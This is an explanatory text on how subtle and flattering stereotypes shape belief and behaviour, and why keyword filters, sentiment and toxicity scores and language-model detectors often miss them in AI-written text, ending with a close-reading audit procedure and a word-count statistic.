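Listeners also draw conclusions about whole groups, sometimes from sentences meant to fight a stereotype, such as "Girls are as good as boys at math." In a comparison like this, the thing mentioned last is usually the standard. People prefer "Zebras are like horses" to "Horses are like zebras" because they think of horses as more typical animals. So the sentence about girls makes boys the standard for mathematical ability.

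In *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, Chestnut and Markman (2018) gave American adults a short summary of real research that had found no difference between the sexes. The summaries differed only in how they worded the equality. Some participants then chose which sex is naturally more skilled, and others chose which has to work harder. The researchers treated needing less effort as a sign of natural ability. They ran the experiment once for maths and once for verbal ability, with 640 people each time. A fifth of each sample answered without reading a summary.

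| Wording of the summary | Favoured boys in maths | Favoured girls in verbal ability |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 67% | 80% |
| Girls do as well as boys | 71% | 62% |
| Boys do as well as girls | 32% | 86% |
| Girls and boys do equally well | 52% | 63% |
| Boys and girls do equally well | 53% | 70% |

People who read a summary of evidence from about seven million students, which said that girls do as well as boys at maths, were no less likely to favour boys than people who had read nothing. The result reversed when the summary said that boys do as well as girls. When the summary mentioned both sexes together, their order made no reliable difference, and the stereotype weakened in both subjects.

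The percentages make these beliefs look firmer than they were, because participants had to pick one sex even if they thought there was no difference. When they rated their confidence from −100 (certain of girls) to 100 (certain of boys), the averages for the two maths comparisons were only −21 and 16. Some people may have been guessing what the writer believed, but the researchers changed only the word order.

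Most readers don't see anything wrong with these sentences. Chestnut and Markman asked another 384 adults to rate whether a single sentence was biased, from −100 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely yes"). Comparisons such as "Girls do just as well as boys at math" averaged −44. Sentences that mentioned both sexes together averaged −71, so readers sensed some difference. Openly unequal sentences averaged 55.

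Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, registered their analysis plan in advance and repeated the maths experiment with 597 adults. They also asked participants to copy out the part of the summary that had influenced them most. Among the 29% who did not pick one of the comparisons, 77% favoured boys after "girls do as well as boys" and 35% after the reverse. Among those who did pick one, the figures were 51% and 29%. So word order still affected people who picked a comparison, but it affected them less.

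Holmes and colleagues also tested how well people could work out what a journalist believes from the order of such a comparison. Those who did well were more likely to follow the hint themselves, which supports the idea that readers infer the stereotype, much as they do with "articulate". When the summary compared children from Montana and Wyoming, whom Americans don't stereotype for maths, picking out the sentence made no reliable difference. The researchers conclude that many people recognise the hint and reject it if it supports a stereotype they know. Their evidence that people reject it is indirect, but two separate teams have now found the basic effect, making it one of the better-supported results on subtle wording.

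None of these researchers told participants that a computer had written the words, and knowing this could change what readers infer. Someone who knows that a language model wrote "Women are really gentle" has no human speaker to suspect of sexism. But an employer may not know that a model wrote a reference letter, or may assume that the manager who signed it agrees with every word. Readers may also still draw the inference from word order, since they can take boys as the standard without thinking about who wrote the summary. These are guesses until someone runs the experiments with text that readers know a computer wrote.

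### From a compliment to a belief about nature

Favourable stereotypes may also make people more willing to believe that groups differ by nature. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013), in *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, tested this with invented newspaper articles about a scientific study. In one version, the scientists had found that Black people were better athletes than white people, even in childhood, and in another that Black people were less intelligent.

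When the researchers asked 50 students whether the article was biased, 74% said yes for the article on intelligence, but only 44% did for the one on athletics. In a separate group of 48, the article on athletics provoked no more negative emotion than one about the seabed.

The researchers then asked 142 students how far nature explains any differences between Black and white people, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average answer was 6.04 after the article on athletics, 4.88 after the one on intelligence and 5.05 after the one on the seabed. A smaller repeat of the experiment gave a similar pattern. Finally, 95 American adults read short profiles of ten men and judged how likely each was to cheat or be involved in a crime. Two of the men had stereotypically Black names. People who had read about Black athletic ability rated these two 5.27 on average, and people who had read about the seabed rated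 them 4.43, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Ratings of the white men did not differ reliably.

Kay and colleagues suggest that people are wary of insults but accept compliments, along with other beliefs they associate with the group. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The samples were small and several results only just reached statistical significance, so the true effects may well be smaller. The articles also presented athletic ability as something scientists had measured in young children, which suggests a biological basis much more strongly than a commentator's "gifted" does. A single friendly adjective is unlikely to have as large an effect.

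Favourable beliefs can also affect the advice people give. In 2010 Czopp asked white participants to act as careers advisers to a high-school student who was struggling in class but excelled at sport. Everyone saw the same file, except that the photograph showed either a Black or a white student. Men who strongly endorsed favourable stereotypes of Black people advised the Black student to put sport ahead of schoolwork, and the white student to do the opposite. Their general dislike of Black people did not predict the advice. Women did not show this pattern, and a result found in only one subgroup needs repeating. But advice to put sport first would harm a struggling student, because fewer than one in a thousand high-school football players become professionals.

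### Performance under a flattering expectation

A compliment sets an expectation, and some people may do worse because they worry about meeting it. Cheryan and Bodenhausen (2000), in *When Positive Stereotypes Threaten Intellectual Performance*, recruited 49 Asian American women who cared a lot about maths. Before a hard maths test, each woman filled in a short survey about her race, her gender or herself as an individual. The race survey included statements such as "Overall, my race is considered good by others". Women who took the race survey correctly answered 71% of the questions they attempted, compared with 81% for those who took the gender survey and 83% for those who took the individual survey. The race survey group also reported more trouble concentrating than the individual survey group.

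A year earlier, Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady had found something close to the opposite. They reminded Asian American women of their ethnicity indirectly, for example by asking whether they spoke more than one language. These women got 54% of the questions right, compared with 49% for women given no reminder and 43% for women reminded of their gender. Cheryan and Bodenhausen explain the difference by suggesting that people gain confidence when they privately think about being good at maths, but feel pressure when they think others expect it of them.

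The explanation is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Cheryan and Bodenhausen had only 16 or 17 women in each group. Two teams repeated the 1999 experiment with larger samples in 2014. Gibson, Losee and Vitiello found the original pattern only after removing participants who didn't know the stereotypes, and Moon and Roeder found no reliable effect. Nobody in any of these experiments received a compliment, so the idea that hearing "You're Asian, so you must be good at maths" makes a person do worse or better at maths is an inference.

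Experiments on benevolent sexism by Benoit Dardenne and colleagues in 2007 came closer to testing remarks. Women who encountered it did worse on a working memory test than women who did not, and worse than women who encountered open hostility. The researchers thought this was because a patronising remark leaves a woman wondering about her competence, while an insult is easy to dismiss. Favourable beliefs have helped people in other experiments. In 1996, for example, Becca Levy found that older people did better on memory tasks after subtle reminders that age brings wisdom.

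### Health and the "Strong Black Woman"

Much of the health research concerns the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman", who copes with anything and looks after everyone else. In 2010 Cheryl Woods-Giscombé reported on focus groups with 48 African American women, who described pressure to seem strong, hide their feelings and avoid depending on others. They said this had helped them and their families survive, but had also strained their relationships and health.

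Surveys give a similarly mixed picture. In 2015, Donovan and West found that among 92 Black college women, stress was more closely associated with symptoms of depression in those who endorsed the ideal more strongly. In 2019, Allen and colleagues examined 208 African American women for signs of long-term physical strain, such as high blood pressure. Among women who had faced racial discrimination, a strong drive to succeed and a sense of duty to help others were associated with more strain, while feeling obliged to look strong and to hide emotions was associated with less.

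This evidence is all correlational. Women under great stress may adopt the ideal because they have to cope, so the stress could come first. The surveys also measured what women expect of themselves, not how often other people had called them strong. To conclude that a language model harms a reader's health by calling every Black woman "resilient", we would need evidence that such descriptions strengthen the ideal and that the ideal makes women ill. Both could be true, but these studies don't establish either.

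Correlations for other groups are mixed. Asian Americans who endorse favourable stereotypes of their group tend to report more distress, but women who endorse benevolent sexism tend to report greater well-being, perhaps because it makes an unequal society feel fairer.

### The dispute over microaggressions

The broadest claim about harm is that many small slights, including compliments like "You speak good English", add up to poorer mental health. Sue and colleagues' account of microaggressions made this idea popular, and in 2017 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld published the best-known critique of it. He argued that researchers had defined microaggressions too loosely and had assumed that most members of minorities take them badly and that the speakers are prejudiced. He did not deny that people experience such slights. The Cato Institute's survey, in which most Black respondents did not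 find "You are so articulate" offensive, supports his doubt about how people take them.

Lilienfeld also criticised the evidence on health, which came mainly from surveys that asked people how many slights they had experienced and how they felt. Someone prone to anxiety or low mood may notice more slights, remember them longer and report more distress, even if the slights did no damage. He recommended that organisations stop training people about microaggressions and circulating lists of them until the research improved.

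Derald Wing Sue replied that Lilienfeld gave too little weight to what people say about their own lives. Monnica Williams answered the scientific points in more detail in 2020. She cited research in which white students who said they were more likely to make such remarks also scored higher on measures of racial prejudice. She and two colleagues had also found that the link between microaggressions and symptoms of anxiety and trauma remained after allowing for a general tendency towards negative emotion. That weakens Lilienfeld's alternative explanation, but a survey can't show whether the microaggressions or the symptoms came first. Lui and Quezada's 2019 meta-analysis, which pooled many studies, found a modest average correlation, about 0.2, between microaggressions and poorer adjustment.

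In the experiments on compliments, researchers decided at random who would hear the remark, so differences in personality should not explain the results. The experiments show that such a remark can cause anger and suspicion within minutes, but nobody followed the participants to see whether they became depressed. The surveys cover a longer period but usually combine compliments with plainly unfriendly treatment. A person who often hears praise for her English may also find that shopkeepers follow her around, and a total score for both can't isolate the effect of the praise.

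## Why do keyword filters and automatic scores miss it?

A company whose chatbot writes thousands of staff profiles and reference letters a day can't have a person read them all, so it will probably check them with software. The usual tools look for forbidden words or score the tone of each text. They catch many slurs and insults, which is mainly what their makers built them for. Four invented sentences help to show how they handle politer text:

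1. "She's so articulate", about a Black lawyer.
2. "Priya is caring, and Tom is brilliant", about two engineers with similar records.
3. "Her dark eyes hold the wisdom of her ancestors", from a profile of an Asian accountant.
4. "The school nurse teaches sex education to gay and straight pupils", from a school's website.

The first three may well reflect stereotypes. The fourth is harmless.

### Word lists

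A keyword filter blocks or flags any text that contains a word on its list. The first three sentences pass because nobody puts "articulate", "caring" or "ancestors" on a list of bad words. Adding them would not help much, because the filter checks only the word and not whom it describes. A filter that blocked "articulate" would also block a speech therapist's report that a three-year-old has become more articulate.

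The same filter may block the fourth sentence because it contains "sex". That word was on a real list, first written to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. Researchers later used the list to clean C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models, and dropped every page that contained any listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined a random 100,000 of the dropped pages. A program sorted them by topic into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

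The filter let polite stereotypes through, and it also removed a good deal of harmless writing by and about minorities. It was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. The filter also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These percentages are approximate because a program guessed the dialects from the wording, but the gap is very large.

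Researchers who measure stereotypes use another kind of list. They collect the traits that people associate with a group, then count how often those words appear in texts about it. Cheng and colleagues did this with personas, descriptions of imaginary people that they had asked language models to write. As one might expect, GPT-4's Black personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its White personas did. But GPT-3.5's White personas contained more of these words than its Black personas, which made the White personas look more "Black-stereotypical".

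The list contained hostile words such as "lazy" and "violent" as well as favourable ones such as "tall" and "athletic". Neither model used the hostile words, so the result depended on a few favourable ones, which also appear in descriptions of other people. One GPT-3.5 persona begins, "A white man is generally tall and athletic with fair skin and light hair." The list also could not detect the themes that did set Black personas apart, because a word list can detect only the stereotypes its compilers thought of, in the words they chose. In one GPT-4 persona, for example, a woman is proud of her hair as a crown handed down by generations of strong Black women.

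### Sentiment scores

A sentiment score rates how positive or negative a text's wording is. The persona studies used VADER, a program with a dictionary of words that people rated from −4 to 4. VADER adds up the ratings of the words in a text, with adjustments for things such as "not", "very" and exclamation marks, and then converts the total *s* to a score between −1 and 1 using the formula *s* / √(*s*² + 15). A total of 4 gives 0.72, and a total of 10 gives 0.93. So a paragraph with half a dozen pleasant words and no unpleasant ones will score close to the maximum, whatever else is in it.

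"Caring" and "brilliant" are both pleasant words, and the second sentence would get the same score if Priya and Tom swapped places. In the third sentence, "wisdom" is pleasant and "ancestors" is neutral, so the accountant's profile also gets an acceptable score.

Someone who saw only the sentiment scores for Cheng and colleagues' personas would have no reason to read the personas themselves. GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93. The individual words that distinguished one group's personas from another's averaged 0.05, and none scored below zero. Many of these words, such as "petite", "headscarf" and "heritage", have no particular tone.

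Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared model-written answers with those real people gave to the same questions about themselves. They used VADER and a second program, based on the neural network RoBERTa, that learned from labelled examples instead of using a dictionary.

| Group | People, VADER | Models, VADER | People, RoBERTa | Models, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
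| Black | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| White | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Multiracial or other | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The models' texts were more positive than people's own for every group, which the researchers see as evidence of benevolent bias. Much of the difference is probably due to the models' positive style when writing about anyone, since the gap also appeared for White people, and in RoBERTa scores it was wider for them (0.18) than for Asian people (0.08). Race may also contribute, because the RoBERTa gaps were widest for Hispanic people (0.33) and Black people (0.26). The very low VADER score for multiracial people's own answers comes from only six participants.

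An auditor who ignored the human answers and only compared how positively the models described each race would have found VADER sentiment scores between 0.91 and 0.95, with the score for White people slightly lower than the rest. By those scores alone, the models would seem to have treated everybody well.

Favourable stereotypes can also appear in negative language. Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, studied speeches about women's right to vote and sit in Parliament. Tone could not separate hostile from benevolent sexism in the 886 speeches that a language model had labelled as sexist. A sentiment program rated 87% of the hostile speeches and 77% of the benevolent ones as negative, and among speeches against women's rights the figures were 88% and 86%. A member who wants to spare women the brutality of politics may describe politics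 in gloomy words while praising women throughout.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. It estimates how likely people are to label a new text toxic. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites a common definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The website or company using the classifier sets a threshold and decides what happens to texts that score above it. "She's so articulate" may annoy the lawyer it describes, but few annotators would call it rude.

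Kocielnik and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier on the sentences ChatGPT had written for BiasTestGPT, their tool for testing other models. The mean score was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every sentence that scored above 0.5 did so because of a word the researchers had told ChatGPT to include. Given "Cindy" and "horrible", for instance, it wrote that Cindy was a horrible person to be around. VADER, a sentiment analysis tool, rated 61.6% of the sentences as positive.

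The researchers had deliberately requested sentences that link social groups with stereotyped traits and activities, such as men with science, because a test for bias needs them. These numbers therefore don't show that the set has little bias. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two older collections that crowd workers wrote to test models for stereotypes, averaged only 0.107 and 0.157. A text can evidently be full of stereotypes and still get a low toxicity score.

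Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, with over five million queries. Perspective, a free service from a Google subsidiary, missed 20.9% of the toxic comments in a collection of mostly explicit ones. It missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, a partly computer-written collection that mostly avoids slurs. Amazon's service missed 8.1% in the first collection and 51.9% in ToxiGen. Google's own service missed fewer of the hateful ToxiGen sentences (35.5%), but it also flagged 39.1% of the harmless ones. Perspective also missed 55% of the offensive posts in Sap and colleagues' collection, which people wrote, so the problem is not limited to computer-written sentences.

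Some of these misses come from the threshold. Given a random hateful sentence and a random harmless one from ToxiGen, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch more hate but also flag more harmless text. Lowering it is unlikely to help much with subtle bias in praise, because a compliment is much milder than the implied hate Hartmann and colleagues tested, such as a claim that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. Any threshold low enough to catch "She's so articulate" would probably flag a large share of ordinary conversation.

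The services also raised false alarms because they relied heavily on group names such as "black". Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless. The word "gay" could also raise the score of the school website's sentence. People who argue against hate speech, or who reclaim a slur for their own group, set off false alarms too. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) describes a similar problem with programs that detect sexism. They often depend on words typical of open sexism, so they miss subtle sexism and may flag a woman who quotes a sexist remark to object to it.

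### Regard

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) recognised part of this problem in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*. When they gave GPT-2, an older model, the phrase "The Black man worked as", it continued with "a pimp for 15 years". In its completion for the White man, he became a police officer, a judge and eventually president. Two popular sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral.

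The researchers therefore proposed a score called regard, which rates how well or badly a sentence makes people think of the group it describes. A sentence's regard can be the opposite of its sentiment. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard, while "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

Three annotators rated each of 360 sentences for both sentiment and regard, and the researchers kept the 302 with a clear majority rating. VADER's scores correlated with people's regard ratings at 0.69 for sentences about reputation and 0.54 for sentences about jobs, where 1 is a perfect match. Job titles are often neutral words with a strong social meaning, which a dictionary of pleasant and unpleasant words doesn't capture. The researchers then trained a classifier on 212 of the sentences. It rated nearly four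 in five of the test sentences correctly, though there were only 30.

Regard is a clear improvement for unflattering portrayals, but it can miss biased praise because of how the researchers collected the ratings. They replaced every mention of a group with "XYZ" before showing a sentence to the annotators, so that the annotators' own prejudices would not affect the result. This was a sensible precaution, but it hid the information a reader needs to suspect bias in "She's so articulate". One of Sheng and colleagues' examples, "XYZ was very bright and was always helpful", is positive in both sentiment and regard, which is the correct rating when the reader doesn't know who XYZ is.

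### Who gets which words

The table shows the expected result for each sentence, based on how the tools work. The stereotype list contains traits that people commonly associate with the group in question.

| Sentence | Keyword filter | Stereotype list | Sentiment | Toxicity | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She's so articulate" | passes | no match unless someone listed "articulate" | neutral or positive | low | positive |
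| "Priya is caring, and Tom is brilliant" | passes | probably matches "caring" | positive | low | positive for both |
| "Her dark eyes hold the wisdom of her ancestors" | passes | may match "wisdom" | positive | low | positive |
| "The school nurse teaches sex education to gay and straight pupils" | blocked for "sex" | no match | about neutral | perhaps raised by "gay" | neutral |

These tools rate words or tone, but the bias lies in who gets which words. Suppose a firm's references call 50 women "caring" and 50 men "brilliant". Swapping the two words throughout would reverse the stereotype but hardly change the set's average sentiment, toxicity or regard. Comparing the women's average with the men's may not help either, because both words are favourable and the two averages could be almost equal.

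*Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) measures what a stereotype is about separately from how favourable it is. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and similarly competent, but when they describe each in their own words, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. Asking people to rate how competent nurses are doesn't reveal that competence is not what comes to mind first.

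Nicolas and Caliskan asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to list the characteristics that American culture associates with many social groups. They used dictionaries of warmth and competence words to measure how often each topic came up for a group and whether the words were at the high end ("friendly") or the low end ("unfriendly"). Differences in how warm the words were explained only about 5% of the differences in how often warmth came up, and the figure for competence was about 6%. These figures rose to 37% and 27% when the researchers replaced group names with surnames typical of Hispanic, Asian and White Americans.

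For example, ChatGPT described engineers and musicians as equally competent, but it mentioned competence more often for engineers, by 1.36 standard deviations. It also mentioned warmth more often for women than for men, by 1.40 standard deviations. That second result is harder to interpret because the words for women and men also differed somewhat in how warm they were, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

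This approach would catch references that call women "caring" and men "brilliant". It shows that a word list can be useful if researchers compare its topics across groups instead of only looking for bad words. But this approach would miss a set of reviews that called Black lawyers "articulate" and white lawyers "brilliant", because both words are favourable and about competence. ChatGPT was describing supposedly common associations, which is different from using them in a letter.

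### Detectors trained on implied bias

Dictionaries and ordinary toxicity classifiers are old or blunt tools. Researchers can catch more by training a model on examples of implied bias or by asking a recent language model to look for it. How much either method catches depends on what the model's makers counted as bias.

In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) had seven chat models complete unfinished questions, such as "Why are" followed by the name of one of 171 groups. They checked the responses with a classifier trained on ToxiGen, because stereotypes are often hateful only by implication. When the models had no added safety instruction, the classifier flagged 12 or fewer of the 4,176 responses from each of six models, and 162 of those from the seventh, Falcon.

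Because a toxicity score picks up only the most jarring answers, Leidinger and Rogers also measured refusals, sentiment and regard. The scores could give quite different impressions of the same model. Starling had no toxic responses and a sentiment score of 91 out of 100, but scored only 41 for positive regard. Reading the answers also revealed a stereotype that a classifier trained to recognise hate would be unlikely to flag. When the researchers removed the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat, Llama 2 completed "Why are Asian people" with "so good at math?"

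Automatic scores miss this bias in large part because of their training examples. Sap and colleagues' annotators recorded stereotypes only in posts that seemed possibly offensive, so a model trained on their answers will have seen few stereotypes in friendly wording. Language models can make a similar mistake without such training. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which words influenced GPT-3.5's choices on sentences from StereoSet. "Athletic", "nurturing", "strong" and "caring" tended to steer it away from picking the stereotype, although each is a stock description of some group.

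Automatic detectors can also misjudge sentences that contradict a stereotype. *StereoDetect* (2025) introduced a training dataset for detectors that includes such sentences, and found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) often mistook them for stereotypes or neutral statements. Larger models should do better, and some developers already use them for this reason. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a system for cleaning training text that first picks out possible stereotypes, then uses a 70-billion-parameter model to check each one for signs of stereotyping. The system scores each sentence and removes only those above a threshold, because it is meant to filter out particularly strong stereotypes. It could therefore correctly identify "Women are really gentle" as a stereotype and still leave it in.

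Standard tests of language models have a similar gap, because the major ones focus mainly on negative stereotypes, as Sun (2026) points out in *From Language to Country to Valence*. Sun collected 12,000 Reddit posts in four languages and kept only those that three native speakers had labelled identically, including whether the stereotype was positive or negative. Six models then chose ten times between a stereotypical and a non-stereotypical version of each post. The score was 0 if a model split its choices evenly and 1 if it always chose the same version.

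For English posts about gender, the models averaged 0.200 on positive stereotypes and 0.293 on negative ones. As Sun makes clear, the score measures how consistent the choices are, so a model that always rejected the stereotype would get the same perfect 1 as a model that always chose it. Tossing a coin ten times for each post would average 0.246. The positive and negative posts also differed in content. The lower average therefore doesn't show that the models are less biased when the stereotype is flattering. The study has carefully labelled examples of favourable stereotypes, but it doesn't establish whether models prefer them.

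The choice of test can even reverse the apparent direction of a model's bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on a decision-making task and a sentence-completion task about the same groups. The model's stereotype scores differed by 0.426, enough for the two tasks to indicate bias in opposite directions.

The most direct recent evidence on how well a language model detects benevolent sexism comes from the speeches in Parliament. Khursheed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 definitions of hostile and benevolent sexism, and each speech with up to five speeches before and after it. Two researchers independently labelled a random 300 of the speeches, which took each of them about 40 hours, and then settled their disagreements. When Claude labelled a speech sexist, it was right 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the category, but it found only 43% to 46% of the cases the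 researchers found. It labelled 32 speeches as benevolently sexist and 14 as hostile, while the researchers labelled 54 and 28.

So Claude was cautious about labelling either kind of sexism, and was not especially bad at detecting it in praise. The speeches were also hard to label. Half ran to more than 890 words, many were in old-fashioned English, and the two researchers agreed only moderately on the sexism labels before they discussed them. A newer model, or shorter and more modern texts, might give better results. Models can also add biases of their own. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), signals of racial identity in a text raised the toxicity ratings given by 18 out of 19 models. For now, a company that used a detector like Claude on its reference letters could take most of the warnings seriously, but could not assume that the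 letters without a warning were free of bias.

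## How does reading generated sentences bring it to light?

Kocielnik and colleagues had ChatGPT write 7,236 test sentences for BiasTestGPT, a tool that gives users a bias score and lets them read the sentences it is based on. In a small trial, one user noticed that a sentence called a Black person articulate and remarked that it was "biased in a different way than you think", a kind of bias the score was not built to measure.

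To run a test, a user names two groups, such as men and women, and two sets of traits or activities, such as science and the arts. ChatGPT writes a sentence that combines a group with an activity, such as "His love for science knows no bounds", and then rewrites it for the other group. The tool checks which version a second language model rates as more probable. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical version is rated higher, so a model with no overall tendency either way would score 50%.

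In the race tests, the stereotypical versions pair white names with pleasant words and Black names with unpleasant ones. A model that tended to put pleasant words next to Black names would therefore look less biased in the tool's results, even if the pleasant word were "articulate", which is a familiar slight when used of Black people.

Kocielnik and colleagues read about 1,500 of the sentences by hand, but only to check whether each one worked as a test. Two of them drew up a list of defects from 150 sentences. Two others then labelled the same 100 sentences, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71. One person labelled the rest and discussed doubtful cases with the others. They found defects in 19.1% of the sentences. The most common was a word used in the wrong sense, as in "She has a drama queen's personality", where "drama" should have meant the art form.

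One of the sentences they marked as defective says that Latisha, "who is often judged for her appearance", is determined to prove that being overweight does not define her worth. The encouragement interferes with a test of whether a model associates a Black woman's name with being overweight, but someone looking for patronising warmth might find it the most interesting part of the sentence. Careful readers can miss something in a text because they are looking for something else.

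The remark about "articulate" came from a separate study with eight participants. Most worked in medicine or social science, and few knew much about how language models work. Each spent about 40 minutes using the tool while thinking aloud, testing a model first for a ready-made bias and then for one they chose themselves. The tool showed every sentence pair as a coloured box that they could open and read. All the participants valued this, and one said it "contextualizes the number a bit more for me".

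This is one remark by one person, and the paper does not include the sentence that prompted it. The remark doesn't show how many of the 7,236 sentences have a similar problem, or how many readers would have noticed. But it is a good example of how someone without technical training can find a bias that nobody had thought to test for.

### What a reader can notice

The participant probably knew that Black Americans have long objected to this compliment. Many phrases are recognisable as biased only to someone who knows their history. "Petite", "smooth" and "almond-shaped" are ordinary words, but Cheng and colleagues connect them with a long tradition of Western films and other media that present Asian women as exotic and submissive. A reader unfamiliar with that tradition would probably see only a flattering description.

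Readers also have a sense of what a writer would normally bother to mention. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016), a study of captions that people wrote for photographs, quotes "A little boy is eating pie without utensils". Nobody would write this unless they thought that people should eat pie with a fork. "The garbage man was not stupid" similarly suggests that the writer expected him to be. It is less clear whether someone who writes "a girls basketball game" thinks of basketball as a male sport or is just giving a helpful detail.

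A reader can also notice what is missing. If a reference for a chemist has three warm paragraphs and never mentions chemistry, a program has no suspicious word to highlight, but someone who has read a lot of references for chemists would notice the omission at once.

Finally, a reader can think of a better comparison than the one on the page. One test in StereoSet compares "The mother was caring" with "The mother was mean". In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a study of StereoSet and three other collections of test sentences, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) point out that thinking of mothers as caring isn't very harmful in itself. The more harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, and a test for that would need to replace "mother" with "father".

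This knowledge can also mislead readers. A reader who knows the history of "articulate" may hear a slight in every use of the word, and two readers will often disagree. A fixed procedure can't prevent these mistakes, but it makes them easier to find.

### A procedure for reading

Close reading means reading whole texts carefully for what they imply, assume and leave out. The steps below show how a company could use it to check the reference letters that its chatbot writes. They combine the methods of several studies, none of which used every step.

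1. Write prompts that differ only in the person's identity. Cheng and colleagues used six wordings, such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself", and collected 15 responses to each wording for every group, so that no single odd response would matter much.
2. Choose the letters to read at random, and choose enough of them. If a telling phrase appears in 3% of letters, someone who reads 50 has about a 22% chance of never seeing it. Someone who reads 100 has about a 5% chance.
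3. Where possible, hide the identities for the first reading. A colleague can replace names, pronouns and mentions of race with neutral placeholders.
4. Take open notes. Each reader works alone and writes down anything that seems odd, without a list of categories. Four of Blodgett and colleagues began this way because they wanted to find problems that other researchers had overlooked, and a ready-made list would have steered them towards familiar ones.
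5. Turn the notes into a coding scheme, which is a list of labels with definitions and examples. The readers compare notes, merge labels that overlap and decide what to do with borderline cases.
6. Have at least two people label the same letters without consulting each other, then measure how well they agree.
7. Count the labels for each group, reveal the identities and go back to the full letters to check what each count consists of.

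The first step is hard because the prompt has to convey the person's identity. Stating that an applicant is white sounds odd because people rarely mention it. Blodgett and colleagues found this problem in test sentences with phrases such as "little white Drew". Names are more natural, but people may not associate them with the intended group. One of the collections used Julius and Tom to stand for different races, and Blodgett and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether such names were reliable.

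Hiding identities also has limits. Cheng and colleagues removed pronouns and explicit mentions of gender, race and ethnicity from personas, then trained a program to identify the group each one described. It was still right for 96% of GPT-4's personas and 92% of GPT-3.5's. A human reader could probably guess many of them too. Personas are an extreme case because they focus on hair, skin and clothes, and a reference letter should reveal less. The company could ask its readers to guess which group each letter's subject belongs to. If they did much better than chance, the letters must differ in more than the names.

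Blind reading also removes information that readers need. They can't tell whether "articulate" is a slight without knowing whom it describes, and the same problem limited the regard score. Blind reading works better for plainer questions, such as whether a letter mentions the applicant's results or how much of it is about personality. Readers can answer those questions first, then learn the identities and look for implied stereotypes.

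The readers should leave the letters as they are, because odd sentences are part of the evidence in an audit. Some BiasTestGPT users wanted to remove or edit such sentences, but another objected that an edited sentence "would no longer be generated".

Kocielnik and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.71 on defects such as a word used in the wrong sense. This is only limited encouragement for the sixth step, because implied stereotypes are harder to agree on. Breitfeller's team, for example, reached only 0.46 when sorting microaggressions into themes.

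### Using word counts to decide what to read

Nobody can remember a thousand letters well enough to compare them. A program can list the marked words, those that appear significantly more often in texts about one group than in texts about a comparison group. Readers can then look up those words first.

Cheng and colleagues took their method for this from the political scientists Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), who explain in *Fightin' Words* why the obvious ways of comparing word counts work badly. Their main example is US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted each word's share of the Republican speeches from its share of the Democratic ones, "to" came out as a leading Democratic word and "the" as a leading Republican one, because large counts vary more by chance. Dividing one party's odds of using a word by the other's instead favoured rare words such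 as "Chinese" and "bankruptcy".

Their solution takes account of how much evidence there is for each word. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the number of times the word appears in the two sets of texts, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the total number of words in each set. The method also uses a prior, which is a starting assumption about how common the word is. Here the prior consists of *a* imaginary uses of the word in *A* imaginary words of text, added to both sets. The difference between the groups is then

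*d* = ln[(*y*₁ + *a*) / (*n*₁ + *A* − *y*₁ − *a*)] − ln[(*y*₂ + *a*) / (*n*₂ + *A* − *y*₂ − *a*)]

Each fraction gives the odds of the word, meaning its uses divided by the uses of all other words. The logarithm makes the measure symmetrical, so that swapping the groups only changes the sign. To see whether *d* is large compared with the variation expected by chance, the method divides it by its approximate standard error:

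*z* = *d* / √[1/(*y*₁ + *a*) + 1/(*y*₂ + *a*)]

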